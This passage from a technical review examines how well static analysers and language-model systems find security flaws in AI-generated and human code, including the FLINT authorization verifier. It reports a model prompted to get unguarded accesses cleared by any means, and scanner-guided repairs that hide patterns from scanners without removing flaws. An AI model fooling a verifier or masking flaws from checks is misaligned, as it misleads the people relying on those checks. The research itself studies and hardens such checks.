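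One trained reviewer checked every program for its target weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). They judged about 421 of the programs (39%) vulnerable. The researchers compared these labels with the results of CodeQL and Semgrep. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from rounded recall and precision.

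| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Vulnerable programs flagged, of 421 | 143 | 227 | 126 |
| Vulnerable programs missed | 278 | 194 | 295 |
| Secure programs flagged, of 659 | 70 | 210 | 40 |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed nearly half. Programs that either tool did not flag were only slightly less likely to be vulnerable than programs overall. About 32% of the programs CodeQL did not flag were vulnerable, as were 30% of those Semgrep did not flag, compared with 39% of all programs.

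A team that ran both tools and investigated every alert would find about 244 of the 421 vulnerable programs, or 58%, but would also investigate about 240 secure ones. Some of those false alarms may point to real flaws of other types, because the reviewers looked only for the target weakness.

Firouzi and Ghafari also state that 61% of CodeQL's results and 65% of Semgrep's matched the human labels. These percentages are inconsistent with the recall and precision they report, which imply agreement of about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. The recall and precision seem more reliable because they fit the shares of programs that each tool classified as secure.

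Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the share that was really vulnerable, although it was wrong about roughly 400 of them. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The share of programs that a scanner flags is

share flagged = true share vulnerable × recall / precision

This gives 0.39 × 0.54 / 0.52, or about 0.40, for Semgrep and 0.39 × 0.34 / 0.67, or about 0.20, for CodeQL. The CodeQL figure is about half the true share. A scanner with equal recall and precision would report the right total even if both were very low, so a plausible total doesn't show that a scanner works.

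### When the scanner is the yardstick

Many researchers still rely on static analysis tools to judge AI-generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine code-generation studies published in leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight used these tools, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

*The Language of Security* (2026) labels a program as vulnerable if CodeQL's default rules find at least one CWE in it. Under this definition, a program counts as secure if CodeQL misses all its flaws, so CodeQL's recall is 100% by construction. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), CodeQL found no instances of six of the 25 weakness types studied. It had no rules for three of the six, so it would have found none of those three whether or not the code contained them.

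Changing the scanner can reverse a result. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code that ten models wrote as an ordinary assistant and as a "secure assistant". CodeQL found fewer distinct types of weakness in the secure version (29 instead of 37), but Snyk Code found more (12 instead of 10).

The circularity gets worse when the same scanner also guides the repairs. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a model fixes code using alerts from CodeQL and Bandit, and the same two tools then measure the improvement. A change that hides a pattern from the scanners scores as well as one that removes the flaw. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this on one benchmark. Scanner-guided repair significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge confirmed a significant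 security gain in only two.

Having a person check the alerts removes part of the problem. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep, based on an expert's audit of alerts on a sample of AI-generated projects. These figures are higher than Firouzi and Ghafari's, perhaps because the expert accepted any alert that matched the definition of its weakness, while Firouzi and Ghafari's labels covered only one weakness per program. An audit of alerts can't measure recall, because the expert never sees the flaws that the tools miss.

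### Scanners against security tests and exploits

Lunghi and colleagues avoided the circularity by comparing alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with three separate measures. All the tasks were in Python, and the comparison covered only working programs.

SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with security tests. Many of the weaknesses it covers have no typical code pattern that a scanner could match. BaxBench consists of web application tasks, of which the researchers used 84. Its measure of security is whether an attack on the running application succeeds. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so it favours the scanners. Its measure of security is also the weakest of the three, because a language model judges whether the code is secure. Two experts who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs agreed on only 33, though the model gave the same label as the experts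 on 28 of those 33.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SecEvalPlus** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| **BaxBench** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
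| Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| **RiskyPy** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed nearly all the insecure programs. DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs over three runs, and about 215 of them were insecure. The scanners flagged 12 programs, nine of which were insecure.

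The scanners' precision was close to what flagging programs at random would achieve, which equals the share of programs that are insecure. For DeepSeek on BaxBench, that share was about 41.0%, while Semgrep's precision was 38.6%. The most frequent alert there was for applications that accept connections on every network address, which the tasks required. On RiskyPy, the scanners' precision was only two to three percentage points above the random level, and their recall was high mainly because they flagged most programs, secure or not.

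Bandit and the free version of Semgrep are simpler than a graph checker. Yu and colleagues used CodeQL and Joern, and checked the results against a working exploit for each task. Their queries targeted the specific weakness in each task, and they counted only alerts on a path through the newly written code. Across 28,984 programs, the queries had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60, and the query results differed from the exploit results on 36.8% of the programs.

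These figures imply that about three-quarters of the programs were exploitable, so alerts were somewhat more informative than random flagging. Some apparent false alarms may have been real flaws, because a failed exploit does not rule out other attacks. However, the researchers knew which weakness to look for and where, and a team scanning new code usually does not. Even so, their queries missed four in ten exploitable programs. The study examined code generators, not how to write queries, so it does not replace the missing direct test.

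In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) collected 1,355 Python programs from three datasets, some of them AI-generated, and kept the 654 in which the scanners Bandit and Semgrep both found nothing. A language model, GPT-5.4 nano, flagged possible flaws in 235 of these programs, then wrote and ran attacks on them. It confirmed or partly confirmed that 95 were exploitable, or 14.5% of the 654.

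The true share could be higher, because the model attacked only the flaws it had proposed. It could also be lower, because some confirmations were only partial and the same model proposed and tested the flaws. Ordinary code that passes a scan is probably safer than this share suggests, because the datasets consist largely of risky or deliberately vulnerable code.

### Where the 97.8% comes from

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate, with six industry tools together missing 97.8% of the formally proven vulnerabilities in a set of AI-generated programs. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and used their own tool, COBALT, to determine what counted as a vulnerability.

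COBALT looks for suspicious patterns in the code and translates them into formulas for Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formulas true. For the memory allocation `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, Z3 checks whether any value of `n` makes the product exceed the largest 32-bit number and wrap around. One such value is 2³⁰ + 1. At four bytes per integer, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic reduces this to 4, so the program would reserve only four bytes for more than a billion integers.

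Such a proof is correct for the formula but may not hold for the program. It lets `n` take any value, so it does not show that an attacker can choose a dangerous one. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit system C normally does this multiplication with 64 bits, and the value above would not wrap around. Some of the findings are real. The researchers selected seven, and six led to a fault or a successful attack in test programs they wrote. But 22 of the 90 proven findings were in Python, where ordinary integers do not overflow, so the paper's explanation that the tools cannot detect integer overflow does not account for those.

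The 97.8% is 88 of these 90 findings. Semgrep flagged the other two programs for using an unsafe text function, not for the overflow. CodeQL flagged none of the 90. COBALT had selected all of them, so the comparison could not reveal flaws that COBALT missed.

The abstract also states that the six tools combined flagged 7.6% of the programs, but this figure (19 of 250) comes from Semgrep and Bandit alone. The researchers ran three other analysers only on the 87 programs in C, and CodeQL only on the 90 programs with a proven finding. The 7.6% is also the share of all programs with an alert, so it doesn't measure recall. Blain and Noiseux's headline figure, that 55.8% of 3,500 programs from seven models were vulnerable, has the same weakness as the 97.8% because COBALT was again the only standard. Many of COBALT's findings were also pattern matches that Z3 had not confirmed.

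Still, the gap the study found in ready-made rules seems real. They often don't cover unchecked arithmetic in memory allocations. Blain and Noiseux consider the gap structural, which seems too strong, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used a very similar flaw in libssh2 to explain why they needed the code property graph. A model could probably write a rule for such arithmetic, but only a test would show how many harmless allocations the rule flags.

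### AI-written and human-written code compared

None of these studies shows whether AI-generated code is worse than human code. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-competition tasks. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which are well behind the strongest current models.

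| Method | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck, static analysis | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Clang-Tidy, static analysis | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Checks while the program runs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% |

The AI-written code looked about as safe as the human code, or safer, in static analysis. But runtime checks, which report memory and arithmetic errors as they happen, flagged it 3.6 times as often as the human code. After the researchers adjusted for the share of tests each program passed and for similarities between solutions to the same task, the odds of a runtime error were still about twice as high for AI-written code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). Most of Cppcheck's alerts concerned code quality, so they did not reliably reflect this difference.

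Results from bounded model checking, which explores all inputs but only a limited number of loop repetitions, slightly supported the opposite conclusion. The method reached a verdict for only 40% of the programs, and it often used inputs that the task rules out.

The runtime difference may matter less to a team that rejects code when it fails tests. Of the AI-written programs, 19% passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human-written ones. Among programs that passed everything, the runtime checks flagged 14 of 764 AI-written programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human-written ones (3.6%). This reversal does not show that AI code is safer, because the AI-written programs that passed are a small and perhaps unusually good selection.

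The mix of flaws may matter more to rule writers than the overall rate. Integer overflows were about eight times as common in the AI-written programs as in the human-written ones, and overflows of dynamically allocated memory were about ten times as common. Reads beyond the end of an array were more common in the human-written programs. Someone who bases rules on the flaws people usually make could therefore focus on the wrong ones for AI-generated code.

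Checkers also have low recall on human-written code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* cites two studies: in one, seven Java tools together missed 70.9% of real vulnerabilities, and in the other, C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities. CodeQL's 66% and Semgrep's 46% on the GPT-4o programs are in a similar range. But those programs are short answers to tasks with a known weakness, so scanners might do worse on large AI-written applications.

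### What models find when they read the code

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied defects of all kinds and found that having a model read the code also has limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions from a description and a few visible tests. Dong selected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra then audited the functions without seeing the hidden tests.

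A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective functions on average. When a rejection in any of eight readings counted, the auditor caught 30.0% of them but also rejected 16.0% of the correct functions. In a smaller comparison, adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective functions flagged from 10 to 25 of 56. False alarms may have risen too, but the sample was too small to be sure.

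Some of the misses may have been unavoidable. Auditors from three model families left 57 defective functions unflagged. Two models later rated these cases and judged that in 44 of them the description left unclear what the function should do.

CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable GPT-4o programs and flagged about 11% of the secure ones. These figures are similar to Dong's, but they can't be used to rank the two methods because Dong's defects were mostly ordinary programming errors that no security rule describes. Language models may be better than static tools at finding security flaws. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a language-model judge clearly outperformed two static tools on 142 human-labeled, AI-written Python programs.

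Dong's tests on scientific data suggest a reason to use both a fixed program and a model to look for faults. Of 140 items with deliberate faults, a fixed program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 and a model flagged 65, but together they flagged 112. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on AI-generated code with model-written security rules and a model reviewer.

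## Flaws the rules miss

In the first version of the MoCQ study, model-written rules found 56 of 72 known flaws in PHP and JavaScript projects. Li and colleagues traced 11 of the 16 misses to incomplete rules, two to calls whose target Joern could not determine, and three to inaccurate type information. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* gives the same breakdown for the later test, in which the rules missed 74 of 343 flaws. Both tests used human-written software.

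| Cause | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete rule | 11 (69%) | 28 (38%) |
| Dynamic or indirect call with no known target | 2 (13%) | 15 (20%) |
| Inaccurate type information | 3 (19%) | 31 (42%) |

Better rules could fix only the misses in the top row. Catching all 28 of these in the later test would have raised recall from 78% to 87%. Catching the other 46 flaws would have required a better graph. The graph may have caused a larger share of the misses in the later test because that test added C, C++ and Java, where programs often choose which function to call through a pointer or an interface.

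Two more causes lie outside this breakdown. The checker may never have analysed the code, or the flaw may be a missing check, in which case there is no dangerous flow to find. Each cause has its own sign and remedy:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The checker never analysed the code | The file is missing from the graph, or the log shows parsing errors or timeouts | Repair the build or the parsing and scan again |
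| The rule is incomplete | The graph contains the source and the sink, but the rule does not select one of them or accepts a useless sanitizer | Change the rule |
| The checker could not resolve a call | Taint stops at a call that has no edge to any function | Add the missing edge |
| A function has no library model | Taint enters the function and does not come out | Write a library model |
| Type information is missing or wrong | The rule finds the call by name, but not once it also requires a type | Supply the type, or match by name and accept more false alarms |
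| The flaw is a missing check | The vulnerable and repaired versions have the same paths from source to sink | Write a rule for this application's policy, or examine each access separately |

To look for these signs, a team needs a flaw that it knows a rule missed, perhaps from a bug report. It can then run the rule in pieces, much as MoCQ does while writing one. If the rule selects both the source and the sink, the team follows the taint from the source to see where it stops. In the invoice application, it might stop at a line such as this, where the request decides which function runs:

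```python
exporters[request.args.get("format")](number)
```

If the checker cannot determine which functions `exporters` contains, it has no call edge to follow. It can also lack type information. If the application gets its cursor from a company package, the checker may not identify the object as a database cursor, so a rule for SQL operations does not select the call to `execute`.

### Code the checker never analysed

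Incomplete scans seem to be common. For *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, researchers ran Semgrep on 20,000 versions of C and C++ code, and every run reported success. But in 79% of cases the output recorded code that Semgrep could not fully parse or rules that timed out, and 113 runs scanned no files. Infer, another static analyser, captured no source files in its original attempt on the computer emulator QEMU. A later run completed without raising an alert in the files of interest.

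The researchers examined 14 vulnerable versions on which Semgrep raised no alert. In five, the scan covered only the files changed in one commit, and the flaw was in another file. In seven, Semgrep scanned the right file but reported parsing problems or timeouts. In the other two, it scanned the right file without reported problems, so a missing rule is the most likely explanation. These cases came from projects in which Semgrep's results had dropped sharply, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, a team that scans only the files in each proposed change can also miss flaws in other files.

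Adding a rule does not always help, even when no existing rule covers the flaw. In 2018 the developers of Nagios, a program that monitors computer networks, repaired three functions that could receive an empty pointer and use it anyway. CodeQL's standard set contained no suitable rule. The researchers copied the functions into a small test project, added one of CodeQL's rules for empty pointers, and planted a simple flaw to confirm that the rule worked. The rule flagged the planted flaw but none of the three functions. CodeQL's library treats pointers as valid unless nearby code suggests otherwise, and here the evidence was in the calling function. Planting a simple flaw is an easy way to find out whether the rule or the analysis beneath it is at fault.

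A tool can also seem to have caught a flaw that it missed, because it raised an alert on the same file. Among the cases the researchers selected for inspection, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts touched a line that the repair had changed. Most of the rest concerned something else in the same files. Someone who tests a rule on a vulnerable file should therefore check that the alert describes the right flaw.

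### Missing edges: the telnetd flaw

The program telnetd, part of GNU InetUtils, lets people log in to a computer over a network. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.9.3 to 2.7 as affected by CVE-2026-24061. It classifies the flaw as argument injection (CWE-88), in which outside data changes the instructions that one program passes to another. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaw let attackers, without logging in, take full control of more than 212,000 devices exposed to the internet.

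The data takes this route:

1. The program reads data from the network and stores some of it in an environment variable, a named value kept outside the program's ordinary variables.
2. Later, it reads the value back by name.
3. It uses `obstack_grow`, a function from a custom memory allocator, to copy the value into a block of memory, where it assembles the arguments for the login program.
4. It starts the login program with those arguments.

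A rule can name the right source and the right sink and still miss this flaw. CodeQL and Joern lose track of the data in step 3 because they have no library model in which data passed to `obstack_grow` becomes part of the memory block. Joern's cautious default for unknown functions evidently did not make up for the missing model. A person reading the rule would find nothing wrong with it, because the missing fact is about the allocator. The fix is a short library model, which a language model could propose and a person could check against the allocator's documentation.

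The passage from step 1 to step 2 can also cause trouble, because the value leaves the program's variables and is later read back by name. Antiproof, built by Shakevsky and colleagues, adds a "virtual edge" between code that writes an environment variable and code that reads the same one. It treats files similarly. In a Git flaw (CVE-2025-48384), one function writes a settings file and another reads it back, but the two handle special characters differently. Antiproof gives the file its own node, connects both functions to it and compares the two functions. This is part of a deliberately broad search that also produces more candidates to sort.

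A checker can trace the complete path that data takes through a program and still miss that the data is unsafe. Four weeks after the telnetd flaw became public, a second vulnerability, CVE-2026-28372, showed that the developers' patch had not cleaned the input sufficiently. A rule that accepted the patch's check as a sanitizer would have raised no alert on the patched program. QLCoder's acceptance test would even have required the rule to raise no alert, because it treats the patched version as safe.

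### When the flaw is a missing check

The SQL injection rule correctly raises no alert on the repaired invoice application, but any user can still request another customer's invoice. If customers have to log in, a further repair is to add the owner to the query:

```python
6      number = request.args.get("number")
7      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = %s AND owner_id = %s"
8      cursor.execute(sql, (number, current_user.id))
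```

The number reaches the same argument of `execute` with or without this repair, and the query text is a fixed string in both cases. The flaw is a missing condition, so a rule that looks for a path from source to sink does not detect it.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) uses a very similar pair of flaws to explain why authorization, the decision about who may do what, is hard to capture in a rule. The paper writes the policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds if user u may act on resource r. Specialists can write down the conditions that make a query safe from injection once, because they are the same in every application, but permitted differs between applications. For example, if colleagues share all their invoices, the code without the owner condition is correct.

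The check can also take many forms. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists five: comparing an object's owner with the user, limiting a query to the user's own rows, calling a permission function, checking a parent object such as the project that contains an issue, and requiring a role such as administrator. Any of these may sit in another function, or in code that the application registers to run before the request handler. To report that a check is missing, a tool has to establish that none of them applies. A rule that cannot do this has to either flag every lookup by identifier or look for one framework's usual guard, which may be present but check the wrong thing.

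Duarte and colleagues tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 disclosed authorization flaws from 25 web applications. Neither tool found any of them, although Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts on the same code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* gives an example outside web applications, a flaw in BlueZ, Linux's Bluetooth software. The developers fixed it by checking that a device had completed Bluetooth's bonding procedure before accepting its connection. The two CodeQL authentication rules that the paper examines look for untrusted data in particular places, and neither includes this requirement.

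A team can still write a rule for a single application, such as one requiring every query on `invoices` to compare `owner_id` with the logged-in user. A language model could draft the rule once someone states the policy, and a graph checker could apply it to every later change. The rule would need exceptions for staff who may see all invoices, and it would be useless in another application.

Duarte and colleagues instead have a model infer the policy. In their system, ABSENTIA, the model writes search patterns for the places where an application declares its routes, reads requests and queries its database. A fixed program uses these patterns to map the routes. The model then takes one route at a time, lists what the route should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break each guarantee.

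ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, though for two of them it also flagged the repaired version. An agent with the same model but without the map found three. Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes its patterns had not detected. In the other eight cases, the model read the right route but did not report the flaw. A stronger model increased the number found on mapped routes from 19 to 22 of 27, but recovered none of the three missing routes.

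The model still gives the verdict in this design. A security reviewer confirmed 42% of a sample of ABSENTIA's reports. When the researchers ran the system five times on each of eight smaller applications, it reported two of the eight flaws in only some runs.

### FLINT: a claimed check has to be proved

In FLINT, a system by Yang and colleagues, a language model lists the data accesses in each endpoint (the function that answers a particular kind of request) and the checks meant to protect them. A program without a learned component then decides whether the checks work. FLINT treats every listed access as needing protection and requires proof from the code that a check provides it. An access listed by mistake therefore causes a false alarm, but a mistaken claim that a check works should not hide a flaw. IRIS, by contrast, lets a model discard alerts that look false, so the model's mistakes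 can hide real flaws.

The model first finds the endpoints. FLINT then gives it each endpoint's code along with the functions it calls, up to two calls deep, and the model fills in a form called an authorization certificate, which has no field for a verdict. The form lists the expression that represents the logged-in user, the objects that the request selects, each access to them and each claimed check, with a line of code quoted word for word.

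The verifier traces whether each value in a claimed check comes from the logged-in user, the request, a stored record or a constant. Unlike taint analysis, it must identify whose value it is tracing, because a useful check connects the specific user to the specific object.

It then calculates how much authority the user has established over the object by the time the access takes effect. The levels are 0 for none, 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for full control. Reading requires 1, and writing, creating or deleting requires 2. Let A⁻ be the level that follows from proven checks alone, and A⁺ the level if the verifier also assumes that the undecided checks in the original certificate work as claimed. Slightly simplified, the result is

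cleared, if A⁻ ≥ required level

definite finding, if A⁺ < required level

lead, if A⁻ < required level ≤ A⁺

A check has to hold on every path to the access, so where two branches meet, the verifier keeps the lower level. Suppose an endpoint continues if the user owns the invoice or if the request contains `force=true`. The ownership branch has level 3, but the `force=true` branch has level 0 because anyone can add that to a request, so the verifier keeps 0.

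For each access it cannot clear, FLINT sends the model an objection and any missing code. The model can respond with another check, but that check counts only if the verifier proves it.

### The token deletion

One of the flaws FLINT found is in an open-source platform for business data. Users of the platform can create access tokens, which let their programs connect to it, and can delete them again. Rewritten in Python and reduced to the essentials, the deletion works like this:

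```python
1  def delete_token(caller, token_id):
2      record = {"owner": caller.id, "token": token_id}
3      if not may_delete(caller, record):
4          raise Forbidden()
5      tokens.delete(token_id)
```

The program never reads the stored token to find out who owns it. Line 2 sets the owner to the caller, so line 3, which looks like a proper permission check, only tests whether callers may delete their own tokens. If that check fails, so does the request. Otherwise, line 5 deletes whichever token the request named, even if it belongs to someone else.

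When Yang and colleagues gave the endpoint's code to the model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. Inside FLINT, the same model's mistake did no harm:

1. The model's certificate lists the deletion on line 5 and claims no check.
2. The verifier finds authority 0 where a deletion requires 2, so it records a definite finding and sends an objection.
3. The model defends the deletion by citing the check on line 3.
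4. The verifier traces the values in `record`. The owner comes from the caller and the token's identifier comes from the request. Nothing comes from the stored token.
5. The verifier rejects the defence, authority stays at 0 and the finding stands.

A safe version would first load the token with a query such as `tokens.get(id=token_id, owner=caller.id)`. The query returns a token only if it belongs to the caller, so the verifier would raise the authority to 3 and approve the deletion. The platform's function for renewing tokens already loads them this way.

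The result depends on one verifier rule, which rejects permission checks on a record built from the caller's own identity. When the researchers switched this rule off, FLINT accepted the model's defence and cleared the deletion.

### How well FLINT works

Yang and colleagues tested FLINT on 69 endpoints from 35 projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The table gives averages across projects. Every method except Semgrep used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

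| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, most confident findings only | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| Model alone, given the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Model's certificate, believed without proof | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
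| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |

The verifier improves on the model alone. FLINT's most confident findings by themselves match the model's recall, with less than half as many false alarms on repaired code. Part of the gain comes from following the order of execution. Without that analysis, FLINT flagged 49 vulnerable versions instead of 61. It missed the other 12 because they contained a real check that did not protect the access, such as one that came too late.

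However, the general coding agents distinguished more pairs than FLINT did. They could search the whole project, and they often correctly judged a repair sufficient when FLINT could not prove it. Claude Code used four to five times as much money and model time per endpoint as FLINT. A team that wants the highest detection rate might still prefer an agent, but it would have no proof that a clean result is correct.

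FLINT may do worse on new code because the researchers developed it while running it on these same datasets, turning crashes and missed flows into general rules. They also wrote the prompts with one model in mind. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, FLINT distinguished only 29.6% of the pairs.

The search for new flaws is more persuasive. FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working exploit on their own installation. In 40 cases the endpoint had no relevant check. In 41 it checked the wrong object, which a rule that tests only whether a check exists would miss.

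FLINT raises many alerts on complete applications. It cleared 335 of the 786 request handlers in five applications and reported a definite finding for 385, or 49%. It sorts its findings by confidence, and only 42 handlers reached the top group. The researchers read 24 of these, the ones for which the model's own output acknowledged the flaw and described an attack. Eight were real or plausible flaws, seven had little impact, and nine were not flaws.

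The verifier gives the same result for the same certificate, but the model can write a different certificate next time. With a second set of certificates for the 69 pairs, FLINT again flagged 61 vulnerable versions, but it flagged 34 repaired versions, up from 21.

### What a clearance guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about cleared accesses. On every path through the analysed code, a check of sufficient strength connects the logged-in user to the selected object before the access takes effect, and the request fails or returns nothing if the user does not pass. The proof relies on five assumptions:

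1. When the analysis follows a call into a function, the running program calls that function too.
2. The expression that the certificate names as the caller is the logged-in user. The verifier confirms only that it does not come from request data.
3. A permission function that passes the verifier's tests really decides whether the user may access the object. It grants the level that the model stated, unless its name suggests less.
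4. A query limited to the user's rows, or a check on a parent object, grants the level that the model stated, unless the code contradicts it.
5. Guards named where the application declares or registers an endpoint run before the endpoint does.

The third and fourth assumptions rely partly on the model's judgment, because the code does not always show what a permission is meant to allow. The researchers tested this by weakening known repairs so that the original attack worked again. FLINT flagged 24 of the 31 weakened versions, Claude Code 27 and Codex 30. In two of FLINT's seven misses, a permission was too weak but its name did not show it.

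The researchers also gave the verifier 2,926 false claims that cited real lines of code, and none led it to clear an access known to be unguarded. They then told a model to get every disputed access accepted by any means it could find in the code. The model produced 50,903 claims in 34 rounds, and the final verifier again cleared no access known to be unguarded.

But the verifier reached this state through repeated repairs. In the first round, the model had cleared three of 34 known vulnerabilities. The researchers wrote a new verification rule for each weakness they found. They found the last weakness after declaring the verifier final, so further attempts could find more.

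The theorem does not cover an access that the model never lists. If an endpoint reads an invoice and also updates the customer's address, but the certificate lists only the invoice, FLINT can prove the invoice access safe and clear the endpoint without examining the update. Omitted accesses caused some of FLINT's known misses, including an endpoint that copied all the fields of a request, one of which was a reference to another object, into a stored record. They may also explain part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's poor result, since that model listed no access in 22 of 141 certificates, compared with 6 for the smaller model. Text in the source code could also mislead a model into leaving out an access.

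Yang and colleagues estimated the size of this gap with a check that uses no model. Of the 335 cleared handlers, 108 called project code that the model had not seen. In most of these, the call was itself a listed access or the called function did not appear to touch stored data. Ten handlers, or 3% of those cleared, might contain an unlisted access. The check cannot detect accesses that the model overlooked in code it had seen.

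A graph checker could narrow the gap further with a simple rule that lists every database operation a request handler can reach. A program could then compare this list with the certificate and block clearance of the endpoint if the certificate omitted any operation. The list would be the same on every run, but it would be complete only if someone had specified which of the project's functions touch the database and the graph contained the calls that lead to them.

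## False alarms and how to sort them

A looser rule often catches more flaws but also flags more safe code. Shakevsky and colleagues measured this trade-off in Antiproof, their system that uses virtual edges to follow data through environment variables and files. When its rules used Joern's ordinary data-flow search, they found 46 of 66 known flaws and produced 2,028 alerts. When the rules checked only whether code that receives outside data can reach a dangerous operation, they found 64 flaws and produced 32,705 alerts, or about 1,700 more alerts for each of the 18 additional flaws. The data-flow search was also much slower and was limited to 20 minutes per project, so it may have missed some flaws because it ran out of time.

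### Where false alarms come from

Li, Jiang and colleagues used Codex to assign one main cause to each of 5,896 false alarms from their study of current open-source projects. They checked 425 of these choices and agreed with 88%. The table shows the results for CodeQL's ready-made rules and for two systems in which GPT-5.4 wrote part of the specification.

| Main cause | CodeQL | IRIS | KNighter |
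|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code treated as a source, sink or other relevant operation | 16% | 55% | 79% |
| Relevant code in another function left out | 36% | 5% | 1% |
| Path that conditions or values rule out | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Path that the program's structure rules out | 16% | 8% | 9% |
| Check, sanitizer or similar operation overlooked | 9% | 21% | 1% |
| Other | 3% | 9% | 6% |

Most of CodeQL's false alarms came from limits of the analysis. For example, if a function leaves its caller to release memory, an analysis that ignores the caller may report a leak. Other false alarms describe paths that can't occur. Suppose the invoice application inserted the number into the query text only in test mode, and ran the query only outside test mode. An analysis that doesn't compare the two conditions would still report a path from source to sink.

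*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a false alarm involving stored data. A Java program puts user input and a fixed text into the same table under different keys, then takes out the fixed text and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both raise an alert because they do not distinguish between the keys.

With IRIS and KNighter, most false alarms occurred because the model marked harmless code as relevant. Someone who reads the rule can catch many of these mistakes before the first scan. The table probably exaggerates this cause somewhat, because when a false alarm had several causes, the researchers gave priority to a wrongly chosen operation. Nearly all of KNighter's false alarms also came from one part of the Linux kernel, so a few bad plug-ins could account for most of them.

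One wrong assumption can produce thousands of false alarms. CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts on gpac, a multimedia project, and 4,827 of them came from a rule that flags code for using a returned pointer without checking that it is not null. The functions behind these alerts never return null when used as intended, so their callers omit the check. A team should therefore group alerts by rule and function before sorting them one by one, since one exception might remove three-quarters of them. It should recheck that exception whenever the functions change.

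Whether an alert is valid can depend on conditions outside the code that the checker reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* describes a warning about a branch that runs only if the kernel's build settings enable a certain hardware feature. The settings for the analysed version disabled it, so the branch could never run. A rule may also treat a configuration file as untrusted, although only administrators can edit it on the company's servers. Other alerts flag something the application has to do, such as accepting connections from other computers.

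The share of false alarms also depends on the kind of rule. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked a scanner's alerts on servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Precision was between 0.79 and 0.93 for problems visible in a short piece of text, such as a dependency with no fixed version. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 when the answer depended on how the program later used a value. Many of the rules a team would want from a graph checker also depend on how values are used later.

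### How precision depends on the number of flaws

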